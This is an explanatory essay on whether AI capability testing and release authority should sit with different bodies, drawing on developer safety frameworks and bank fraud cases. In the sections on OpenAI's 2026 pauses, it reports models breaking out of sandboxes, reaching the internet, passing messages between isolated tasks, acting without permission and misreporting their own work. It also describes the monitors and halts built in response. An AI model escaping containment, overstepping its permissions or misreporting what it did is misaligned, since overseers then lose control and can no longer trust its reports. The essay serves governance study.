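# Separating the evaluation of AI systems from control over what depends on it

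## The two functions and the case for separating them

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Mostly, the same companies then use the results to decide whether to release a model, add more safeguards first, or slow or stop training. Critics want to split the two roles, so that outsiders measure what a model can do and someone other than the developer has the power to act on the results.

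The first half of that idea gained ground in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's and called for other developers to do the same. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation on testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI development. Giving evaluators access leaves open who can act on what they find.

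Evaluation, or measurement, means producing a finding about what a model can do or how risky it is. Control means the authority and practical ability to operate whatever depends on that finding. This is institutional control, which *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from technical control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor or stop an AI system, while institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. A developer may be able to shut a system down but have nobody in a position to make that decision against the company's interest. (Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.)

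### One release decision, four jobs

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. In its published policy, the developer named in advance certain abilities it considers intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test in which novices attempt a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose the result converts to a score on a scale where 100 is the limit. The developer releases the model if the score is below 100, and otherwise adds safeguards before releasing it.

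Using a test to decide whether to release an AI system involves four tasks. The first is to write down, before testing, a limit such as 100 and what happens if the score reaches it. The second is to run the test and report the score. The third is to decide whether the score counts as reaching the limit, which is seldom simple arithmetic because scores carry error and testers disagree about unusual runs. The fourth is to hold back the release if it does.

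So there are four jobs: measuring, setting the trigger rule (the rule that ties a finding to an action), judging whether the result satisfies the rule, and operating the dependent mechanism, here the release. The terms "evaluation" and "control" usually cover only the first and last, though a good deal of the power lies in the other two. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a written rule leaves as much discretion as before and only moves it to whoever words the trigger, takes the measurement or confirms that the result counts.

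The literature on auditing divides the work slightly differently. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, divides an audit into developing it, collecting evidence and judging evidence. These three steps cover measuring and judging, but not who operates the mechanism afterwards. The trigger rule appears in the paper's recommendation that developers commit, before the audit, to what they will do at each level of result.

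### What accountants separate, and why

Accountants call this division of work separation, or segregation, of duties. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2025) states that no single employee should be able to authorise a transaction, record it in the books and take custody of the resulting item. For example, someone who signs the cheques should not also reconcile the bank account. The aim is to prevent any one person from being able to "commit an irregularity and cover it up".

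The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets the standard for federal agencies, adds a fourth duty, review. Different people should authorise transactions, record them, review them and handle the assets, so that no one person controls all the key aspects of a transaction. Barings Bank, where one man both traded and kept the records, is the textbook case of what can happen when these duties are not separated.

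The four duties fit the four jobs tolerably well.

| Job | In the release example | Accountant's counterpart | How its holder alone could defeat the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Run the test and report a score | Recording | Report the most convenient of several runs |
| Setting the trigger rule | Fix the limit at 100 | Authorisation | Raise the limit |
| Judging | Decide whether the score reaches 100 | Checking | Call the result inconclusive |
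| Operating the mechanism | Release the model or hold it back | Custody | Release it anyway, or act too late |

The comparison with accounting is weakest for authorisation. In accounting, an authorisation usually covers a single payment, whereas a trigger rule covers a class of cases in advance, so whoever judges an individual case also does some of the authorising.

A larger difference is where the duties are divided. In an accounts office, they are divided among people who work for the same employer. A developer could copy that by keeping its test team apart from its product team, and this would catch many honest mistakes. But both teams would still answer to one chief executive, who could overrule them. GAO calls this danger management override, and concedes in its standard that separating duties reduces it but doesn't eliminate it, because people can collude. Where there are too few staff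 to divide the duties, GAO asks managers to design another safeguard. Both concessions matter for AI, because a developer's whole leadership may want the same release and few people anywhere are competent to run the tests.

### Who could hold the jobs

In the most common arrangement, the developer both evaluates its AI systems and controls the decisions that depend on the results. Auditors would call its tests a first-party audit, one that a company conducts on its own products. Even proposals for shared restraint can take this form. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an OpenAI scheme under which each company would individually adopt common limits and promise not to cross them until its safety work had caught up.

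Most of the reform proposals from 2026 would have outsiders measure while the developer keeps control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party evaluation of developers' systems and practices, and verification of their safety claims, based on deep access to non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends access comparable to that of the developer's own risk staff, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and editorial control for the evaluators. An evaluator with all of this could see nearly everything and publish most of it, but would still have no power to hold back a release.

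The reverse is also possible, with the developer measuring and an outsider in control. Bank regulators have for decades let large banks calculate their own risks and then required capital in proportion to the result. An AI regulator could similarly decide on releases using test results that the companies supply.

Both functions can also lie outside the developer. A single agency might run the tests and license the release. Something close to this exists in aviation, where Stein and colleagues found American public bodies heavily involved in all three of their audit steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead want one team inside each developer, with employee access, independent funding and authority to halt a short published list of actions. Alternatively, two bodies can share the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual move to this arrangement,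 in which companies first share their own test results, independent third parties later take over testing, and regulators eventually use those tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model.

Which of these suits AI depends partly on the kind of industry it is. In the nine regimes, public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm to third parties was high, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. All four conditions apply strongly to AI. The study describes who audits what but does not test whether the public regimes caught more problems.

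### Why measure from outside

Suspicion of developers' self-testing is often put as a worry that they will lie. The case is better without that assumption.

Suppose a model's true capability is 103 on the scale above, so it should stay in the laboratory. The test is noisy, and repeated runs scatter around 103 with a standard deviation of 4. The limit of 100 is three quarters of a standard deviation below the true value, so a single run gives a passing score, under 100, about 23% of the time. If the team instead runs the test five times independently and uses the lowest score, the model fails only if all five scores are 100 or above. The chance of that is 0.773 to the fifth power, or about 28%, so the model passes about 72% of the time.

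This can happen without anyone cheating. The first run gives 104, and an engineer notices that some test questions had leaked into the training data, which would inflate the score. The second gives 101, and somebody finds that the automatic grader was giving credit for half-finished answers. The third gives 98, and nobody looks for a fault. Each correction is reasonable on its own. The bias comes from deciding when to stop, because a team that wants to ship examines bad results more closely than good ones.

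Real scores can evidently be several points off, though they seem to vary less than those in the example. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that puts many models on one scale. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, a score of 154.0 with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. With a standard deviation of 2, a single test would pass the model only 7% of the time, while using the lowest of five scores would pass it 29% of the time. The error rate is smaller than in the example, but picking the lowest score still makes it about four times as high.

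The company can easily remedy this without an outsider by fixing the number of runs in advance and averaging them all. In the original example, the average of five runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8 and falls below 100 only 5% of the time. An outsider would still give readers of the company's report a reason to believe that the company followed this rule, since they cannot see any runs it left out.

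Averaging does not, however, correct a test that underestimates a model's abilities. A model's score depends on how hard the testers work to draw its abilities out, by rewording the questions, giving it software tools or training it further on similar tasks. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, calls it an open scientific question how far evaluations can bring out everything a model can do. If a half-hearted effort lowers the model's scores by four points, they will centre on 99. The model then passes a single test 60% of the time and passes on the average of five tests 71% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. Only someone who wants to find an ability, or at least doesn't mind finding it, has much reason to work hard at drawing it out.

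The same goes for choosing what to test. According to the AI Security Institute, one advantage of independence is that an outsider without conflicts of interest can pick the risks as well as check the answers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that companies' internal auditors sometimes favoured problems that were easy to measure and fix. It also describes critics inside companies whose research went unpublished or whose warnings managers suppressed. An outsider whom the company picks and pays may come under similar pressure. Economists tested this possibility directly on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

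### Why control from outside

Suppose these problems have been fixed, so that outside evaluators run the test properly and report 103, and everybody accepts the figure. The developer can still raise the limit to 105, arguing that its safeguards have improved. It can commission another study and leave the model with early customers in the meantime. Or it can go ahead despite the result. Raji and colleagues observe that audited companies can simply ignore the results, which is why the last of their five design features for an audit system covers what must be done after the audit. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, says in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

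The case for independent control holds even if nobody doubts the measurement, because a developer can gain from disregarding it. A developer that holds a model back immediately bears the whole loss of sales and competitive lead, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Delaying a limit is also often enough to defeat it. If a model is commercially valuable for six months, a six-month dispute about its score delays the limit until the model has lost that value.

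Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision depends on protections and powers that his plan leaves out. The bank cannot stop the supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can escalate in known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish has neither this protection nor these powers.

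Outsiders without such powers can still achieve more by publishing their findings than the argument so far would suggest. Raji and colleagues report that outside audits of algorithms, by people with no authority over anyone, have led to voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and the recall or redesign of deployed systems. But those systems were already in use, and their owners could withdraw them. Publication works through embarrassment, customers and courts, all of which take time. When a decision can't be reversed, as when a company releases a model's weights and anyone can copy them, only a power to act beforehand is useful. GAO draws a similar line between preventive and detective controls and tells managers to consider preventive controls first.

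Outside control fails when nobody uses it. The Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, yet it never took the strongest step available to it before the bank collapsed in 2023. Outside control also does not make up for bad measurement, because a regulator with full power to stop a release will still approve a model whose developer has reported only the lowest of five scores.

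### What a second body adds and what it costs

If both functions are taken away from the developer, giving them to two bodies instead of one can make abuse less likely to succeed. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of falling under the developer's influence. If one body holds both functions, abuse has a 10% chance of succeeding. If the functions are split and abuse requires both bodies to fail, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, assuming the failures are independent.

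That tenfold gain rests on two assumptions. One is that the failures are independent. If both bodies depend on the same funder, and fear of displeasing it would compromise both at once, the risk that both fail rises back towards 10%. If half of each body's risk comes from the shared funder, the joint risk is a little over 5%. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the two. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out ownership by developers and any payment that depends on the findings, and it asks for several evaluators at each company. Those conditions limit the developer's direct control, but a donor who supports several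 evaluators and also holds shares in the developer could satisfy all of them. The pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, with contributions from all the developers, would stop any one company from cutting off funding to its critics, but two bodies that drew on the same pool would still share a funder.

The other assumption, which is easier to miss, is that each body can stop the abuse without the other. Giving measurement to one and control to the other does not ensure this. If the controller must accept the measurer's number, a captured measurer is enough for abuse to succeed, and so is a captured controller who ignores an honest number. Abuse then succeeds whenever either body fails, which happens 19% of the time, so two bodies are worse than one. An accounts office avoids this problem because one employee's work checks the other's, and a false entry won't match the bank statement.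 The equivalent for AI would be a controller who can order a new test and a measurer who can publish a finding that the controller has ignored.

Two vetoes also mean more wrongful refusals. If each body independently has a 10% chance of blocking a harmless model, at least one of them does so 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the time. Adding the second body therefore cuts successful abuse by nine percentage points and raises wrongful blocking by nine points. If dangerous and harmless models were equally common, the second body would be worth having whenever a successful abuse did more damage than a wrongful refusal. If only one model in ten were dangerous, the abuse would have to be nine times as damaging. People who expect a bad release to be catastrophic are therefore more likely to favor a second veto than people who expect it to be merely embarrassing.

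### The case for leaving both with the developer

The developer knows the system best. Its staff chose the training data and watched the model change over months. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Someone who knows where a model behaves oddly will test it better than an outsider with a standard set of tests. But part of this advantage exists because the developer decides what outsiders may see.

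Speed also matters. The AI Security Institute expected its lightest round of tests to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its most thorough to take several weeks. An outside decision would add to that time. This is too slow when an AI agent is already misbehaving, so the developer must be able to shut it down at once. Advocates of separation need not take that power away, because they object to the developer's sole right to approve a release. The delay then affects releases, where a few weeks' wait costs the developer money and perhaps weakens its position against competitors.

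Secrecy is also a concern, because every additional person with access to a model's inner workings could leak them to rivals or foreign governments. Developers take this risk seriously enough to limit what evaluators may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluator had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up competitors. Some of that caution must be justified, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

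The immaturity of the science is another reason to hesitate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The AI Security Institute also judged the field too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe. With measurements this poor, an outsider with the power to impose a binding limit may enforce the wrong one. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want such limits, admit that a limit can be set so low that it disrupts safe work or so high that it lets danger through. A developer can correct a bad threshold quickly, but it can discard a good one just as quickly, and weak measurement leaves an interested party more room for judgement. Poor measurement is therefore a clearer argument against hasty rules than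 in favour of the developer.

The objection that separation weakens responsibility is harder to answer. A company that tests and releases its own model is fully responsible for the outcome. When the jobs are divided among three organisations, each has an excuse. The evaluator can say it only measured, the regulator that it relied on the evaluator, and the company that it had a licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would address this by making a named person responsible for every consequential decision and recording who objected and who overrode them. That might work, provided the law also keeps the developer liable for harm after someone else has approved the release.

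## Company safety frameworks: the developer measures and decides

A developer that keeps all four jobs usually publishes a safety framework, a document explaining how it will do them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these frameworks tend to share. In them, a company describes when it will test its models, how hard it will try to draw out their abilities, when it would halt development, who oversees the process and how it may change the rules. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

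California and the European Union now have laws on these matters, but the best-known frameworks are still largely voluntary. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal duties that go beyond its policy, and OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to match the European and Californian rules.

### Who decides at each company

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current in early December. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's own experts assess the models and draft the report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees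 have no financial stake in the company. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Outside review is compulsory when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. These terms are fairly strong, since the reviewers see almost everything and may publish their disagreements. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their findings can arrive five weeks after the executives decide. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model is highly capable. If its executives wrongly conclude that a model is not, the review that might have caught their mistake is not compulsory.

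OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

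Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Version 3.1 added a governance section, which the critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin and still dependent on internal judgement.

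| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own experts, with outsiders as it sees fit | Its own staff, with outsiders as it sees fit | Its own staff, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| Who judges the result | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Who can allow an exception | The same two executives, plus the board and trust if the argument rests on rivals' risks | Leadership, subject to reversal by the board | The same body, by accepting the safety case |
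| Who can rewrite the framework | The board, on the two executives' proposal and after consulting the trust | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google |
| Compulsory outside review | For heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or at the trust's request | None for every release | None for every release |

### Astra, from test to release

In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model, for skill at computer attacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is rated Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The framework does not specify how many systems count as "many". A model is also rated Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

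On 6 August, after a few days of results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

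On 18 August OpenAI went further and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) links the decision partly to a separate incident, in which an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

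On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so, and described the safeguards for its release.

OpenAI did all four jobs here, writing the threshold, running the tests that settled the matter, judging the results and choosing how to respond. It handled the early steps better than a skeptic might expect, treating doubt as enough reason to act and publishing an awkward finding within a day. The last step is harder to assess from outside. OpenAI stood to earn money from Astra, and it decided that its own safeguards were good enough for a model at the top of its danger scale.

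### Separate teams, same executives

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate the teams that assess models from the teams that develop them, so that people who want to release a model can't rerun a test until they get the score they want.

Anthropic has added other checks. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report and could object if the public version were misleading. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

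But the executives still set the timetable. In the earlier example, the model's true score is 103 and the limit is 100. Suppose the testers need two weeks to draw out its full ability and have reached only 99 after one. If the chief executive allows them one week, they will honestly report 99 and the model will pass, even though the product team hasn't touched the test and the testers have done nothing wrong. The pressure is real. In September 2026, The New York Times reported on staff warnings and expedited testing at OpenAI.

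Under OpenAI's framework, executives also decide whether the separate team continues to exist. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The testers are also employees whom the company can dismiss. It dismissed three safety researchers in October, for reasons the two sides dispute.

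### Thresholds that move

Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes replaced fixed rules with judgement. In October 2024 the company replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its next security standard had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

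There are legitimate reasons for such changes. Anthropic says that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that testing every three months left too little time to improve the methods. A company that still had to use its 2023 tests would now be measuring the wrong things. Anthropic also publishes a log of the changes, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

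The threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a revision. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If computing power and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective training by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

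In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how its threshold for AI speeding up research applies if other sources of progress dry up. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and that the tools bring it back to normal. AI is then doubling the speed of research, but the threshold is not crossed because the overall rate hasn't risen. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. That is defensible, but it is also a choice about when the company's strictest commitments apply. The same threshold defines the "highly capable" models that can trigger compulsory outside review.

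Changes like this make successive reports hard to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds revised since the previous report for both automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A reader who learns that a model is below a threshold has to check whether the threshold has changed since the last report.

### If a rival goes first

Competition has loosened the frameworks more openly. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. However, because the last condition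 is relative, the standard it sets falls whenever the least careful company weakens its protections.

Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever anyone else did. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model. It makes the same promise when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control.

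These two situations leave a large gap between them, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four such competitors and each has an 80% chance of being careful enough. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four are careful enough is only 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Uncertainty widens the gap, because Anthropic has not promised to wait when it lacks strong evidence about its competitors. It does say that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

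The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but it depends on how much the company would lose by pausing, how dangerous its rivals are and how much good it would do by staying ahead. A company that wants to continue has a reason to favor answers that let it do so. Requiring the board and the trust to approve such arguments is a sensible response and probably the most important division of power in Anthropic's policy, though both bodies still rely mainly on a report that the company's staff wrote.

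### When companies stop themselves

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, which critics of the frameworks have to explain. After the August pause, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company says this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

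During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Neither fault is one of the framework's three tracked abilities, so no capability threshold seems to have required the cancellation.

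Anthropic has since taken a similar step. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program), reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks meant to be separate. The company resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

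OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. A central system can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI wants safety cases to support such decisions, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

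Of these measures, the automatic stop comes closest to binding the company itself, because nobody has to decide, while the job is running, whether stopping is worthwhile. The company could still change the settings, though. For the 35-second halt, the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, so they don't include the time executives spend deciding whether to give it, which could be weeks.

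Under OpenAI's framework, its leadership, with the board above them, could order or prevent the September pause, and they decided when it ended. Staff could raise the alarm but not compel a halt. OpenAI did not announce the outside assessors described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* until 16 November. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general set out when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the board's safety committee could also halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. That power would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, but the terms referred to releases, and the September pause concerned training.

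The pauses are evidence that executives will sometimes give up time and money for safety, though fear for the company's reputation may have contributed, since they came after a summer of well-publicised incidents. As far as anyone has reported, the leadership wanted these pauses, so they don't show how the frameworks would perform if the safety staff wanted to stop and the chief executive did not.

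## Barings Bank: one man traded and kept the records

Nick Leeson ran futures trading in Singapore for Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, and he also ran the office that recorded his trades. In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended taking several duties away from him. A manager agreed, but nothing changed. The bank collapsed on 26 February 1995, after Leeson had lost about £827 million on trades he had hidden. The official inquiry's findings appeared that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

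### Account 88888

Barings sent Leeson to Singapore in 1992. His authorised business involved futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson was supposed to buy where the price was lower, sell the same amount where it was higher, and reverse both trades when the prices converged. Barings called this switching. It carried little risk, because a fall in the index would cost about as much on one exchange as it earned on the other.

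Leeson began making unauthorised bets almost at once and lost money on them. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry, he put the bets in account 88888. This was nominally an error account, which holds trades that staff cannot yet match. In July 1992 he had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London.

He also used it to fake profits. On 26 January 1995, account 88888 bought 16,276 Nikkei contracts from one of the switching accounts at a price of 18,210. Leeson had the settlement staff change the prices of such trades afterwards, and the books showed an average of 18,378 for this one. Each point was worth 500 yen per contract, so the extra 168 points moved 16,276 × 168 × 500, or about 1.37 billion yen, from the hidden account to the switching account. Barings had traded with itself and gained nothing, but switching looked highly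 profitable.

The gap between his reported and actual results widened every year, as figures in *Not Just One Man* show.

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, to the collapse | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Leeson could falsify the books, but he still had to pay the exchange. It demanded margin, a deposit that rises as a position loses money, and he asked Barings in London for the cash. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that London sent it without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades (Hansard, 1995). Managers seem to have thought they were lending to clients, but they did not question why such loans would total more than £300 million against about £31 million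 of collateral.

*2020 hindsight* (Dubow, 2020) puts the cash sent to Singapore at £221 million by the end of 1994 and £742 million by the time the bank collapsed. The bank's recorded capital was about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The loss was therefore more than twice the bank's capital even before the cost of closing Leeson's positions raised it to £927 million.

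Leeson had sold options that made money only if the Japanese market stayed calm. He responded to the Kobe earthquake of 17 January 1995 by buying futures on a huge scale while prices fell. According to The Independent, inspectors in Singapore later concluded that Barings could probably have saved itself by acting before February, since the losses at the end of January were only a quarter of the final figure.

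### The audit of August 1994

The auditors called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers". They wanted him to stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the Singapore exchange and the bank. The regional operations manager, Simon Jones, told them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately. Leeson kept all these duties, and no senior manager in London checked whether he had given them up.

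Cost is part of the explanation. The auditors had also asked for an experienced person to run the back office, and management replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. Leeson's apparent success mattered too. The Independent reported that concern about his power gave way to unwillingness to upset a profitable business, and that the audit had recommended keeping him for the sake of profits. His reported profit of £28.5 million for 1994 was more than a quarter of the group's draft pre-tax profit. The people who could have taken the record-keeping away from him were judging his value by the records he kept.

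Some evidence was outside Leeson's control. Baring Securities, another company in the group, received details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. On 11 January 1995 an official at the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings about a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888, which Leeson had removed from London's daily reports. The official complained that he could not get an adequate explanation just because Leeson was away, The Independent reported.

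Outside checks also failed. Leeson's external auditor in Singapore judged the controls satisfactory. The Bank of England normally required banks to give notice before taking on an exposure above 25% of their capital, but in 1993 it gave Barings an informal concession. It then took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The inquiry could not determine whether that delay contributed to the collapse.

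### Front office, back office

The standard remedy starts by separating the front office, where traders make deals, from the back office, which records the deals, confirms them with the other party and makes the payments. The two offices should have different bosses. Leeson's settlement staff would have had much less reason to rewrite prices for him if they had not reported to him.

Banks also require two people to approve any large payment or change to a record. This works only if the second person sees evidence that the first did not supply. Barings had a second approver of sorts in its London office, which had to send the money before Leeson could spend it, but London relied on figures from Leeson's office.

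Independent evidence comes from reconciliation, in which someone who didn't make the trades compares the bank's records with those of an exchange, another bank or a customer. On 24 February 1995, Barings' managers believed the bank had sold 30,112 more Nikkei contracts in Singapore than it had bought. Leaving out its trades with account 88888, it had bought 21,928 more than it had sold. The error was 52,040 contracts, and anyone who compared London's figures with the exchange's records for all of Barings' accounts could have found it.

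Finally, risk managers and auditors should report to senior people outside the trading business, who must make sure the problems found are fixed. The inquiry's lessons for management, as listed by the Reserve Bank of Australia, make top management and the board's audit committee responsible for this. At Barings, the only people who reported on whether Leeson's job had been split were the Singapore managers who had promised to split it.

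### Société Générale: separate offices, 74 alerts

By 2008 the French bank Société Générale had most of these protections. Its operations division, which recorded and settled trades, was independent of the traders, and the bank had separate risk and accounting divisions. One trader, Jérôme Kerviel, still lost the bank €4.9 billion. The bank's internal inspectors explained how in *Mission Green* (2008). The bank had an interest in portraying its managers as deceived rather than complicit, but the inspectors documented its failures in detail.

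Kerviel's desk had a net market risk limit of €125 million. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bought futures worth €49 billion, almost 400 times that limit, betting that European share indices would rise. He hid this by entering fake trades in the opposite direction, so the net position looked small. His manager checked the net position against the limit and found nothing wrong.

The back office would normally have exposed a fake trade when it asked the other party to confirm it. Kerviel therefore chose kinds of trade that nobody confirmed straight away. Some were with a subsidiary of the bank, some named the other party only as "pending", and others had start dates weeks ahead. He cancelled them before the check and entered new ones. Société Générale's inspectors found 947 such trades, and the bank had no control at the time that covered cancelled or changed trades. Kerviel had no authority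 over the back office, but he could alter the data it worked from.

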